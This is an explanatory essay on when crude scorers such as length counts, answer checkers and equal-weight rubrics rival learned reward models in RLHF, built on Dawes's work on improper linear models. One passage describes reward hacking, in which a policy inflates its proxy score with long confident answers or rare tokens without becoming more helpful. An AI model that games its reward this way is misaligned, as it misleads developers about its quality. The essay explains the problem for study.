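# When crude heuristic scorers rival learned reward models, and why it matters

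## What a reward model does and what counts as a crude scorer

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a language model's answer. During training, developers adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. The usual reward model is a large neural network that learns to score answers from many thousands of comparisons in which people picked the better of two. A few lines of code can instead score an answer by counting its words, measuring how many of them also occur in a reference answer, or checking whether its final number matches the answer key. These crude scorers have few or no parameters learned from data, and on some tasks they work about as well as the neural network.

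Developers turned to learned reward models for tasks where nobody could write the goal down as a rule. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares a thermostat with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A simple rule can score the thermostat, giving one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and zero otherwise. A scorer for the explanation has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness, which have no formula. People can still say which of two explanations they prefer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from such choices. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists the assumptions behind the method, including that numbers can capture preferences and that a higher score corresponds to better behavior.

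### One round of training

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution, because for any prompt it gives some probability to every possible answer. One round of training has four steps:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, for example "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?"
2. The policy generates several answers. Generation involves chance, so the answers differ.
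3. The scorer gives each complete answer one number.
4. The training program changes the policy's parameters slightly, so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring answers less likely.

In each update, the program computes the parameter change that would make a given answer more likely and multiplies it by a measure of how good the answer was. It repeats this over many batches of prompts. The scorer affects the policy only through this measure, so a developer can replace a compute-intensive network with a word count without changing the rest of the training loop.

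### How a learned reward model gets its scores

In the standard design, a reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that people prefer A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability because the formula uses only the difference between them, so a single score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

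To train the network, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompts and record which answer people chose. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the chosen answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if people chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty, usually in a single pass over the data, because further passes tend to overfit. Lambert reports that the reward model for OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method the company reused for ChatGPT, was trained on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Once trained, the network can score new answers without further help from people.

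### From scores to updates

The training program still has to decide whether a score of 2.0 is good or bad for a particular prompt. Older methods train a further large network to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

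advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table below shows this for four answers under two scorers, a learned reward model and a program that gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to any other.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Advantage | Answer checker's score | Advantage |
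|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 2.0 | +1.63 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D (wrong) | 0.5 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.58 |

The two scorers push answer A up by nearly the same amount, but the reward model leaves B unchanged while the checker pushes it down along with the rest. A scorer needs to put the answers in a good order with sensible gaps between them. Its scale doesn't matter, because multiplying every score by ten would change none of the advantages. If all the answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt, which is a risk with any scorer that has only two possible outputs. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, which makes a complete tie less likely.

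Most versions of this training also hold the policy near its starting point. The full objective is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference's, averaged over the policy's answers. If the policy is four times as likely as the reference to give some answer, that answer contributes log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, this subtracts about 0.055 from the reward.

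The penalty matters most for scorers that learned from examples. A reward model is trained on comparisons between an earlier model's answers, and its scores become less reliable as the policy's answers become less like those. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the penalty also slows training, and that several recent projects with rule-based rewards have dropped it. They consider dropping it riskier when a learned model or an LLM judge supplies the reward.

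### Inputs and combination

A scorer can be crude in its inputs, meaning what it measures about an answer, or in how it combines those measurements into one number. A length count is crude in both ways because it has one input and nothing to combine. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) goes only slightly further, rewarding solutions to mathematics problems for their format and length without using correct answers. BLEU, a score from machine translation research, measures word overlap with a reference answer and applies a fixed formula.

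An answer checker is a kind of verifier, which is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. For the question about primes, the checker finds the number the policy put in a marked box, compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For code, the checker runs the program on test inputs. It may require every test to pass or give partial credit for each test passed. Developers often add points for following the required format, as Ackermann and colleagues describe, so the reward is the sum of a correctness term and a format term.

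Open-ended requests have no answer key, so developers often grade the answers with an LLM judge, a language model that follows a written grading prompt. The judge may give an overall verdict or use a rubric, a list of criteria that it marks as met or unmet. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion requires exactly five artifacts, another requires each to come from a different culture and period, and others cover clarity and style. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), rubrics are becoming the default for reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks.

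The marks on a rubric still have to be combined into one number. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) sorts the criteria into hard rules and principles, gives each kind a weight, and divides the weighted count of criteria met by the highest possible weighted count. With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria met. The weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a rubric has five hard rules and five principles. One answer meets four rules and two principles, and another meets two rules and all five principles. With equal weights, the second answer leads, 0.70 to 0.60. If hard rules count double, the first answer leads, 0.67 to 0.60.

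The weights in such a formula usually come from somebody's judgment. Lambert's book includes a prompt for having a language model write the rubric and give each desirable criterion a weight from 1 to 5, with −1 or −2 for common mistakes. No one estimates these weights from preference data, as one would in a regression.

A learned reward model estimates its weights during training. Its last layer multiplies each number in the network's long list representing an answer by a weight and adds up the results, as in a regression. But training also adjusts the network that produces the list, so the reward model learns what to measure as well as how much each measurement should count.

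| Scorer | Inputs | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Length count | Crude: number of words or tokens | None |
| BLEU | Crude: word overlap with a reference answer | Fixed formula |
| Answer checker | Narrow: match with a known answer, or test results | Fixed rule, often 1 or 0 |
| Equal-weight checklist with an LLM judge | Rich: a language model's verdict on each criterion | Crude: share of criteria met |
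| Learned reward model | Rich: a network's learned representation of the answer | Fitted weights |

The checklist is the case most likely to mislead, because its arithmetic is simple but the measurements behind it may not be. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, the verifier that marks the criteria is a language model with eight billion parameters, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend heavily on the quality of the verifier. A scorer could also combine carefully fitted weights with simple measurements, as in a regression on word count, number of headings and number of bullet points. So if an equal-weight checklist matches a learned reward model, that is evidence that simple weights can be enough, but not that simple measurements can.

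The rows overlap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats training on checked answers as a special case of training on a rubric, where a program can verify every criterion. On this view, an answer checker is a checklist with one item. An answer checker is also given the correct answer, which an ordinary reward model is not, so comparing the two partly measures the effect of having an answer key.

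### What it means to do as well

The usual test of a scorer is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Guessing gets half the pairs right. Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and ranking them by length gives A, C, B, D. Four answers make six pairs, and the length ranking gets five right, an accuracy of 83 percent.

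*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that pairwise accuracy does not depend on how far apart the scores are. The paper's definition also counts a tie as a mistake whenever people had a preference. Suppose people had a preference in all six pairs of four answers, and only answer A is correct. An answer checker ranks A above the other three and ties those three with each other. Its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as guessing, but it never ranks a worse answer above a better one, which may be all a developer needs for a mathematics problem.

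Accuracy also describes how a scorer performs before a policy is trained against it. Training maximizes a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality developers want but cannot measure directly. Ackermann and colleagues apply the term to learned reward models, rule-based rewards and LLM judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about rubrics, since training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, even if that differs from what the rubric's writers intended.

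Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward while the intended quality stays the same or falls. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to increase a reward model's score. He distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, because the problem is in what the score measures.

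When a crude scorer ranks answers nearly as well as a learned reward model, a developer has reasons to train on either. The crude scorer costs less, and anyone can inspect its rule. Research on human judgment gives some reason to trust it, because formulas with equal weights have long rivaled fitted ones at prediction. The learned model can distinguish between answers that a simple rule scores the same, and it can score answers to requests for which nobody has a rule. Similar accuracy does not settle the choice, because two scorers can be right equally often but wrong about different answers, and training will push the policy toward the mistakes that its scorer rewards.

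## Simple formulas against experts and regression

Psychologists have tested formulas against experts since the middle of the twentieth century, and their work has produced two claims that people often merge. The first is that a formula predicts better than an expert who combines the same information by judgment. The second is that a formula with crude weights predicts about as well as one with weights fitted to data. A learned reward model is itself a fitted formula, so a developer who wants to replace it with an equal-weight checklist needs evidence for the second claim, not just the first.

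### Formulas against expert judgment

The psychologist Ted Sarbin predicted college students' grades with a regression, a weighted sum whose weights best fit past cases. Its two inputs were students' high school class rank and their score on an entrance test. Harford recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) that the regression was more accurate than clinical psychologists who had the same data and much more.

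In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl gathered between 16 and 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with a formula's, depending on which ones count as relevant. The formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one, according to the passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. More than ten years later, Meehl still knew of only one study that favored the clinicians, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg argued that even this one did not.

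Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, described two limits of this research in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972). The researchers gave judges and formulas the same coded inputs, so the comparison left out anything a clinician notices only in person, such as liking or disliking a patient. They also measured success by validity, the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Correlation measures how well a method ranks cases, but critics objected that it ignores how serious particular mistakes are, such as turning away a good student. Dawes later replied that a graduate school with a fixed number of places needs only a good ranking.

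Later reviews of many more studies reached much the same result. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covered 136 studies and found formal methods almost always equal or superior to human judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage at about 10 percent. Formal methods did substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. These averages combine many kinds of formal methods, so they provide little evidence about whether the weights need fitting.

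*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that experts do worse than formulas mainly because they combine information poorly. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

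### The Oregon admissions study

Dawes's best-known evidence on crude weights comes from his own department. In the spring of 1969, faculty members rated 111 graduate students admitted between 1964 and 1967 on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). On average, between five and six faculty members rated each student. Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three inputs that the admissions committee had seen: Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of the student's college on a scale from 1 to 6.

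The committee's ratings at the time of admission correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings. A regression on the three inputs reached 0.38. Dawes cross-validated the regression by estimating the weights on one half of the students and testing them on the other half, because weights nearly always predict better on the cases used to estimate them than on new ones.

He then standardized the three inputs, so that GRE scores in the hundreds and grades between 3 and 4 had the same average and spread, and added them up with equal weight. This sum correlated 0.48 with the faculty ratings, a higher correlation than the committee's or the regression's.

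The committee's figure is the least reliable of the three. It covers only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. With so few students, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the results of both formulas. All 23 had also been admitted, so the comparison leaves out the applicants the committee rated lowest, and a narrower range of ratings usually lowers a correlation. The comparison between equal weights and regression uses the full sample and is more reliable, although a gap of 0.10 among 111 students could still be partly due to chance.

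### Six ways to make the same prediction

In 1974, Dawes and his colleague Corrigan presented the Oregon result alongside four others. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire to predict whether each would later be diagnosed with neurosis or psychosis. In two others, students predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten inputs, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings. Eighty other Illinois students made the predictions in one study, and 41 Oregon students made them in the other. In the last, a laboratory task, people estimated the value of ellipses from their size, shape and grayness, and learned the right answer after each trial.

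The table below, from Dawes's 1979 article, gives the validity of six methods on each task.

| Task | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Cross-validated regression | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Illinois grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
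| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

Each column answers a different question:

- The judge column shows how well people predict unaided, on average.
- The model of the judge is a formula that imitates one person's predictions. It tests whether people would do better if they applied their own weights consistently.
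- Random weights have the right direction for each input but an arbitrary size. They test whether anything beyond direction matters.
- Equal weights test the simplest formula that uses every input.
- Cross-validated regression tests how well fitted weights work on new cases.
- Optimal weights are the best possible for the cases at hand. They set a ceiling for any weighted sum of these inputs, and nobody could know them beforehand.

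The equal-weight formula had higher validity than the average judge on every task. Only 5 of the 29 clinical psychologists beat it, and none beat the regression. But some of the judges were not experts. Graduate students predicted the grades, and subjects in an experiment valued the ellipses.

Equal weights beat cross-validated regression in two of the table's three separate comparisons. They did better on the Illinois grades (0.60 against 0.57) and the Oregon ratings, but regression did clearly better on neurosis and psychosis (0.46 against 0.34). The two rows on Illinois grades count as one comparison because they cover the same students and outcomes, which is also why their last four columns are identical.

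Sample size accounts for part of this pattern. In 1972 Dawes attributed both wins for equal weights to samples too small for stable regression weights, and in 1979 he suggested that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per input to outperform equal weights. The Illinois data had nine students per input, and the psychiatric data had 78 patients. The explanation fits the Oregon data less well, since its 111 students and three inputs give 37 students per input, or about 18 in each half of the sample.

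A simple sum can work well even when the true formula is not a weighted sum. In the ellipse experiment, the right answer came from multiplying the three measurements in pairs and adding the products. An equal-weight sum still correlated 0.97 with the right answers, because increasing any one measurement always increased the total.

### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

A model of a judge is a regression formula fitted to the judge's predictions instead of the outcomes, then used in the judge's place. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, worked out when such a model should predict better than the person it imitates. In his data on psychiatric diagnosis, the model was more accurate than its judge for 26 of the 29 psychologists. In the studies of Illinois grades, it was more accurate for all 80 Illinois judges and 40 of the 41 from Oregon.

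Dawes at first attributed this to the regression's consistency. He argued that a person may weigh aptitude and past performance sensibly, but that tiredness, boredom or an unusually strong previous application also affects each judgment. The regression keeps the person's way of weighing the evidence and removes these other influences.

In 1972 he wrote of this explanation, "I was wrong." If the judges' principles made the models work, random weights should do worse. An assistant programmed a computer to draw random weights 10,000 times for each task, keeping only the direction of each input. As the table shows, the average random formula had higher validity than the models of the judges on three tasks and lower validity on two. The judges knew which inputs mattered and in which direction, but their sense of how much each one mattered added little. Equal weights did better still, as they must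 on average when every input is weighted in the right direction.

A learned reward model is also a model of judges, and it can average out some of the noise in their individual choices, as Dawes first supposed. But Dawes's models were given their inputs, so his result applies only to a reward model's weights, not to what it learns to measure.

Dawes knew of one published exception to the pattern of models outperforming the experts they were based on. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to identify which 30 of 60 firms had gone bankrupt within three years of their financial statements. Using five financial ratios they had requested, the officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly on average, while the models of the officers classified 72 percent correctly. Because 77 percent of the officers beat their own models, Libby suggested that skilled experts might be an exception.

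Goldberg then noticed that a few extreme firms heavily skewed many of the ratios. He rescaled the ratios to remove the skew and rebuilt the models from the same judgments. This time, 72 percent of the models beat the officers they imitated. The formula was still a weighted sum, so the reversal came from how Goldberg prepared the inputs.

Dawes found that a cruder rule, the ratio of assets to liabilities, classified 80 percent of Libby's firms correctly, compared with about 78 percent for regressions that other researchers had cross-validated on the same task. Only 9 of the 43 officers did better than this ratio. But its lead over regression was only about one firm in 60, and a ratio chosen because it did best on these firms will probably do worse on others.

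### Crude formulas without a fitted rival

When a physician asked Dawes whether he could predict how well the physician and his wife got along, Dawes proposed subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. The evidence for this formula does not compare its crude weights with fitted ones. In records kept by one partner in each of 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy couples made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Among 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness, although neither count was a significant predictor alone. The correlation was 0.81 in a study of 28 couples in Texas, but the subjects rated their happiness after keeping the records, which may have influenced their answers.

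In the other example, the Denver police wanted in 1974 to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they expected to be better at stopping an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets would cause far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and arrived at three criteria: stopping power, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria without deciding how much each one should count. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet with the highest total had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one the police were using,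 and the city council accepted it.

This procedure resembles a rubric with experts as the graders. Nobody compared the totals with an outcome, so it is not evidence of predictive accuracy. Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were inferior to another bullet on both effectiveness and harm, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight. The experts' ratings had therefore narrowed the choice considerably before any weights were applied. For Dawes, the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add."

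### Equal weights against regression on new cases

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, point out a slight imbalance in the early studies. Dawes and Corrigan cross-validated the regressions but not the equal weights. This matters little when researchers choose each weight's sign beforehand, as Dawes did, because no part of the formula is then fitted to the outcomes.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected the imbalance in 1999 by cross-validating every method on 20 data sets, half of them from a regression textbook. The tasks were paired comparisons, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They scored each method by pairwise accuracy, as is done with reward models, but against measured outcomes rather than people's preferences.

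They also tested take-the-best, a rule that does no adding. It ranks the inputs by how often each one favors the right option when the two options differ on it. It then goes down the ranking and chooses the option favored by the first input on which the two differ. Minimalist, a simpler rule, does the same with the inputs in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages.

| Method | Inputs used per decision | Correct on known data (fit) | Correct on new data (prediction) |
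|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the training data best but lost nine percentage points on new data. Equal weights lost four, so they must also have taken something from the training data, most likely the direction of each input. They finished one point ahead of regression, which supports the claim that crude weights match fitted ones but is too small a lead to show that they beat them.

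A larger comparison from 2015 reversed the order. *Learning From Small Samples*, by Şimşek and Buckmann, used 63 data sets on subjects from biology to sports, each with 13 to 601 objects. They trained every method on half the objects and tested it on pairs from the other half. Logistic regression got 74.7 percent of the pairs right, a decision tree 74.6, take-the-best 74.3, the single best input 73.4, and equal weights 72.5. Their logistic regression is in effect the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted sum as the score, so it is closely related to a learned reward model.

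Equal weights came last in that test, by 2.2 points. However, they generally had the highest accuracy when the methods had seen only a few training pairs. The two comparisons suggest that fitted weights do worse than equal weights with very little data and gain a small advantage as data accumulate. The problem is especially severe for investors because asset returns are so noisy. Harford cites an estimate by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal that fitted weights for a portfolio of 50 assets would need about five centuries of data to beat equal shares reliably.

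### Two inputs against 137

Courts in the United States use a commercial program, COMPAS, to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. It had assessed more than one million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) showed that a linear formula with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which uses 137. In the same study, 400 people recruited online each read short descriptions of 50 defendants. They got 62 percent of their predictions right, against 65 percent for COMPAS.

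This formula is crude because it uses only two inputs, but its weights still come from data, so it is not evidence for or against equal weights. It shows that a few good inputs can carry most of the predictive information, which is a separate reason a simple scorer might do well. Farid believed that the other inputs added nothing. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), he reports that more complicated algorithms never improved on the two-input version. The systematic review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* (2022) likewise found that logistic regression predicts reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

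The finding about untrained people did not hold up as well. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment under the original conditions and found similar accuracy, 64 percent for people and 65 percent for COMPAS. But those conditions helped the participants. They saw only five facts about each defendant and learned after every guess whether it was right, and about half the defendants reoffended.

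Lin and colleagues varied these conditions across four data sets. For violent crime, where only 11 percent of defendants were rearrested, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time. People who got feedback were right 83 percent of the time, and people without it only 60 percent, because they consistently overestimated the risk. COMPAS's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since predicting that nobody will be rearrested is about as accurate.

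For this reason the researchers also measured how well each method ranked defendants by risk. In two of the data sets they could add ten more facts, such as employment and drug use. These improved the regression's ranking but did little for people's. The regression's yes-or-no accuracy did not improve, because few defendants had a risk above 50 percent and the best guess for almost everyone was still "no." Extra inputs can therefore add information that doesn't show up in a coarse measure of accuracy.

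The widest gap appeared in a southwestern state where 9 percent of offenders returned to prison. People who had the additional facts but no feedback placed 58 percent of the eventual reoffenders in the riskier half of their rankings, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The LSI-R, a standard checklist of risk factors, placed 74 percent there, and the regression, which Lin and colleagues fitted to data from the same state, placed 80 percent.

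## Why equal weights lose so little, and when they lose a lot

Equal weights beat regression on the Oregon admissions data but lost to it on psychiatric diagnosis. A little algebra explains both results. The validity of an equal-weight sum depends only on how many inputs it has, how well each predicts the outcome, and how strongly they correlate with one another.

### The validity of an equal-weight sum

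Suppose a formula adds up M inputs to predict an outcome, and a researcher has standardized the inputs and the outcome to have mean 0 and variance 1. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, so the derivation takes three steps:

1. Covariances add, so the covariance of the sum with the outcome is the total of the inputs' validities.
2. Each input adds 1 to the variance of the sum, and each pair of inputs adds twice its correlation. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance is M + M(M − 1) × r̄, where r̄ is the average correlation between inputs.
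3. The outcome's standard deviation is 1, so only the sum's standard deviation remains in the denominator.

validity of the sum = (total of the validities) / √(M + M(M − 1) × r̄)

Dawes gives this formula in a footnote. For three inputs that each have a validity of 0.3 and correlate 0.2 with one another, the sum has a validity of 0.9 / √4.2, or about 0.44, well above that of any one input. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the sum would reach 0.52. If they correlated perfectly, it would stay at 0.30, because the second and third inputs would only repeat the first. With ten inputs that have the original validity and correlations, the sum reaches 0.57, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.67.

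The same algebra explains why equal weights must beat random ones on average. If you average thousands of formulas with random positive weights, the differences between the weights cancel and leave an equal-weight sum. Some of the formulas' errors cancel too, so the average predicts better than a typical formula.

### The flat maximum

In the example with three inputs, equal weights are also the best possible weights, because the inputs are equally valid and equally correlated. When inputs differ, equal weights lose something. The amount follows from a relation that holds for any weighted sum of the same inputs:

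validity of a sum = validity of the best sum × correlation between the two sums

It holds because the best sum's errors are uncorrelated with every input, so no other weighting of those inputs can predict them. Equal weights therefore do well whenever the equal-weight sum correlates highly with the best one.

Such correlations are usually high. Dawes compares X + 2Y with 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The covariance of the two sums is 2 + 2 = 4 and each sum has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate 4/5, or 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different variable. The equally weighted sum, X + Y, correlates 0.95 with 2X + Y. If 2X + Y were the best formula and had a validity of 0.50, equal weights would have a validity of 0.47, or 0.49 if X and Y correlated 0.5.

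Decision researchers call this a flat maximum because a graph of validity against the weights is nearly level around its peak. The graph becomes flatter with more inputs. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, credits the statistician S. S. Wilks with proving in 1938 that almost any positive weighting of many positively correlated inputs gives the same predictions. Suppose all inputs correlate 0.2 with one another, and one formula counts half of them double while another counts the other half double. The two formulas correlate 0.86 with two inputs, 0.94 with ten and 0.96 with twenty. The correlation rises because what the inputs have in common makes up more of both sums as inputs are added.

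Wainer tried to estimate the average loss. With uncorrelated standardized inputs, a wrong weight reduces the variance explained (validity squared) by the square of the weight's error. Using 0.4 where 0.5 would be best lowers it by only 0.01. Wainer supposed that the best weights were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and that a formula used 0.5 for all of them. The article gives the average loss as 1/96 of the outcome's variance per input, but the integral comes to 1/48, twice as much. At that rate, three inputs would lose about 6 percent of the variance.

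The theorem also covers fewer cases than its wording suggests, because four uncorrelated inputs with weights in that range would explain, on average, an impossible 108 percent of the outcome's variance. Wainer's conclusion that prediction very rarely calls for unequal weights is therefore stronger than the theorem supports, though it does match long experience in testing. Bert Green, a psychologist whose work Wainer built on, remarked that test makers since the Army Alpha, an American intelligence test from the First World War, had discarded poor questions and added up the rest. Attempts to weight the questions differently had brought little improvement.

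### What it costs to estimate weights

Regression estimates its weights from a sample, so it fits the sample's noise along with the real pattern, and a few extreme cases can shift the weights substantially. Equal weights avoid both problems because they are fixed in advance. In 2010 the psychologists Clintin Davis-Stober, Jason Dana and David Budescu made this precise by treating an equal-weight formula as a regression with one input, the sum of the original inputs. Its single coefficient varies less from sample to sample than the separate coefficients of an ordinary regression, although it may be further from the truth on average.

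A standard approximation shows how large the cost is. If the best weights would explain a share R² of the variance, weights fitted to n cases with M inputs explain less on new cases, by about

(1 − R²) × M / n

In the sample used for fitting, the fitted weights appear to explain more than R² by about the same amount as they fall short of it on new cases, so the total drop is about twice that amount. In the study of Illinois grades, with 90 students and ten inputs, the best-fitting weights had a validity of 0.69 in the sample. The approximation implies 0.59 on new students if the regression used all 90, or 0.53 if it used half of them. The cross-validated figure was 0.57, so estimation error could account for most of the drop.

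The loss from equal weights is the same at any sample size. Regression's loss shrinks as the sample grows, and it falls below that of equal weights once the number of observations per input exceeds (1 − R²) divided by the variance that equal weights lose. The table below applies this threshold to three uncorrelated inputs whose validities always total 0.9.

| Validities of the inputs | Equal weights | Best weights | Variance lost by equal weights | Observations per input needed for regression to catch up |
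|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | none | never catches up fully |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.02 | about 36 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.08 | about 8 |

Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 observations per input falls between the last two rows. It suits moderately unequal inputs. Dawes says the number needed in general depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the inputs correlate.

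According to Wainer, Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth recommended equal weights in 1975 for small samples, but not for samples large enough to show, by a significance test, that the true weights differ. Wainer objected that equal weights lose little even when the true weights are known exactly. A large enough sample will make even a trivial difference between weights statistically significant, so significance is a poor reason to abandon equal weights. But Wainer's argument that the loss is small depends on the assumption that no useful input has a very low weight.

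### When equal weights fail

If two uncorrelated inputs have validities of 0.6 and 0.05, weighting them equally gives a validity of 0.65 / √2, or 0.46, while the best weights give 0.60. The equal-weight sum is worse than the first input alone because half of what it adds up is almost pure noise. Adding the second input at equal weight would help only if its validity were above about 0.25. Regression would need only a dozen or so cases to do better than equal weights here.

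Wainer's remedy is to drop weak inputs and any input whose direction is unclear. This works, but it requires knowing which inputs are weak. If that knowledge comes from data, choosing the inputs is already a rough form of fitting, with weights restricted to 1, 0 and −1.

Other conditions can also make equal weights fail:

- **Wrong signs.** If one of the three inputs in the earlier example enters with the wrong sign, the validity of the sum falls from 0.44 to 0.19. Two errors make it negative.
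- **Inputs that work against each other.** The flat maximum depends on inputs that do not correlate negatively. If X and Y correlate −0.5, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate only 0.50. At −0.8 they don't correlate at all. A checklist that rewards both brevity and completeness may have this problem, since answers that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. The weights then largely decide which answers win.
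- **Inputs that should count negatively.** Suppose the number of correct statements in an answer has a validity of 0.5, the total number of statements has a validity of 0, and the two counts correlate 0.5. The best formula subtracts half the total from the number correct and reaches 0.58. Adding them equally gives 0.29. Statisticians call the second count a suppressor, because subtracting it removes an irrelevant part of the first.
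- **Interactions.** Dawes's argument requires that a higher value on each input predicts a better outcome whatever the other inputs are. Technical detail may improve an answer for a specialist and spoil one for a child. If the two situations are equally common and the effects equally strong, detail has no validity overall.

Fitted weights solve all of these problems except the last. A regression on technical detail and type of reader would still add the two, so it would do no better than equal weights. Capturing their combined effect requires either another input that represents the combination or a model that can learn it, such as the network in a learned reward model.

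### What plentiful data means for reward models

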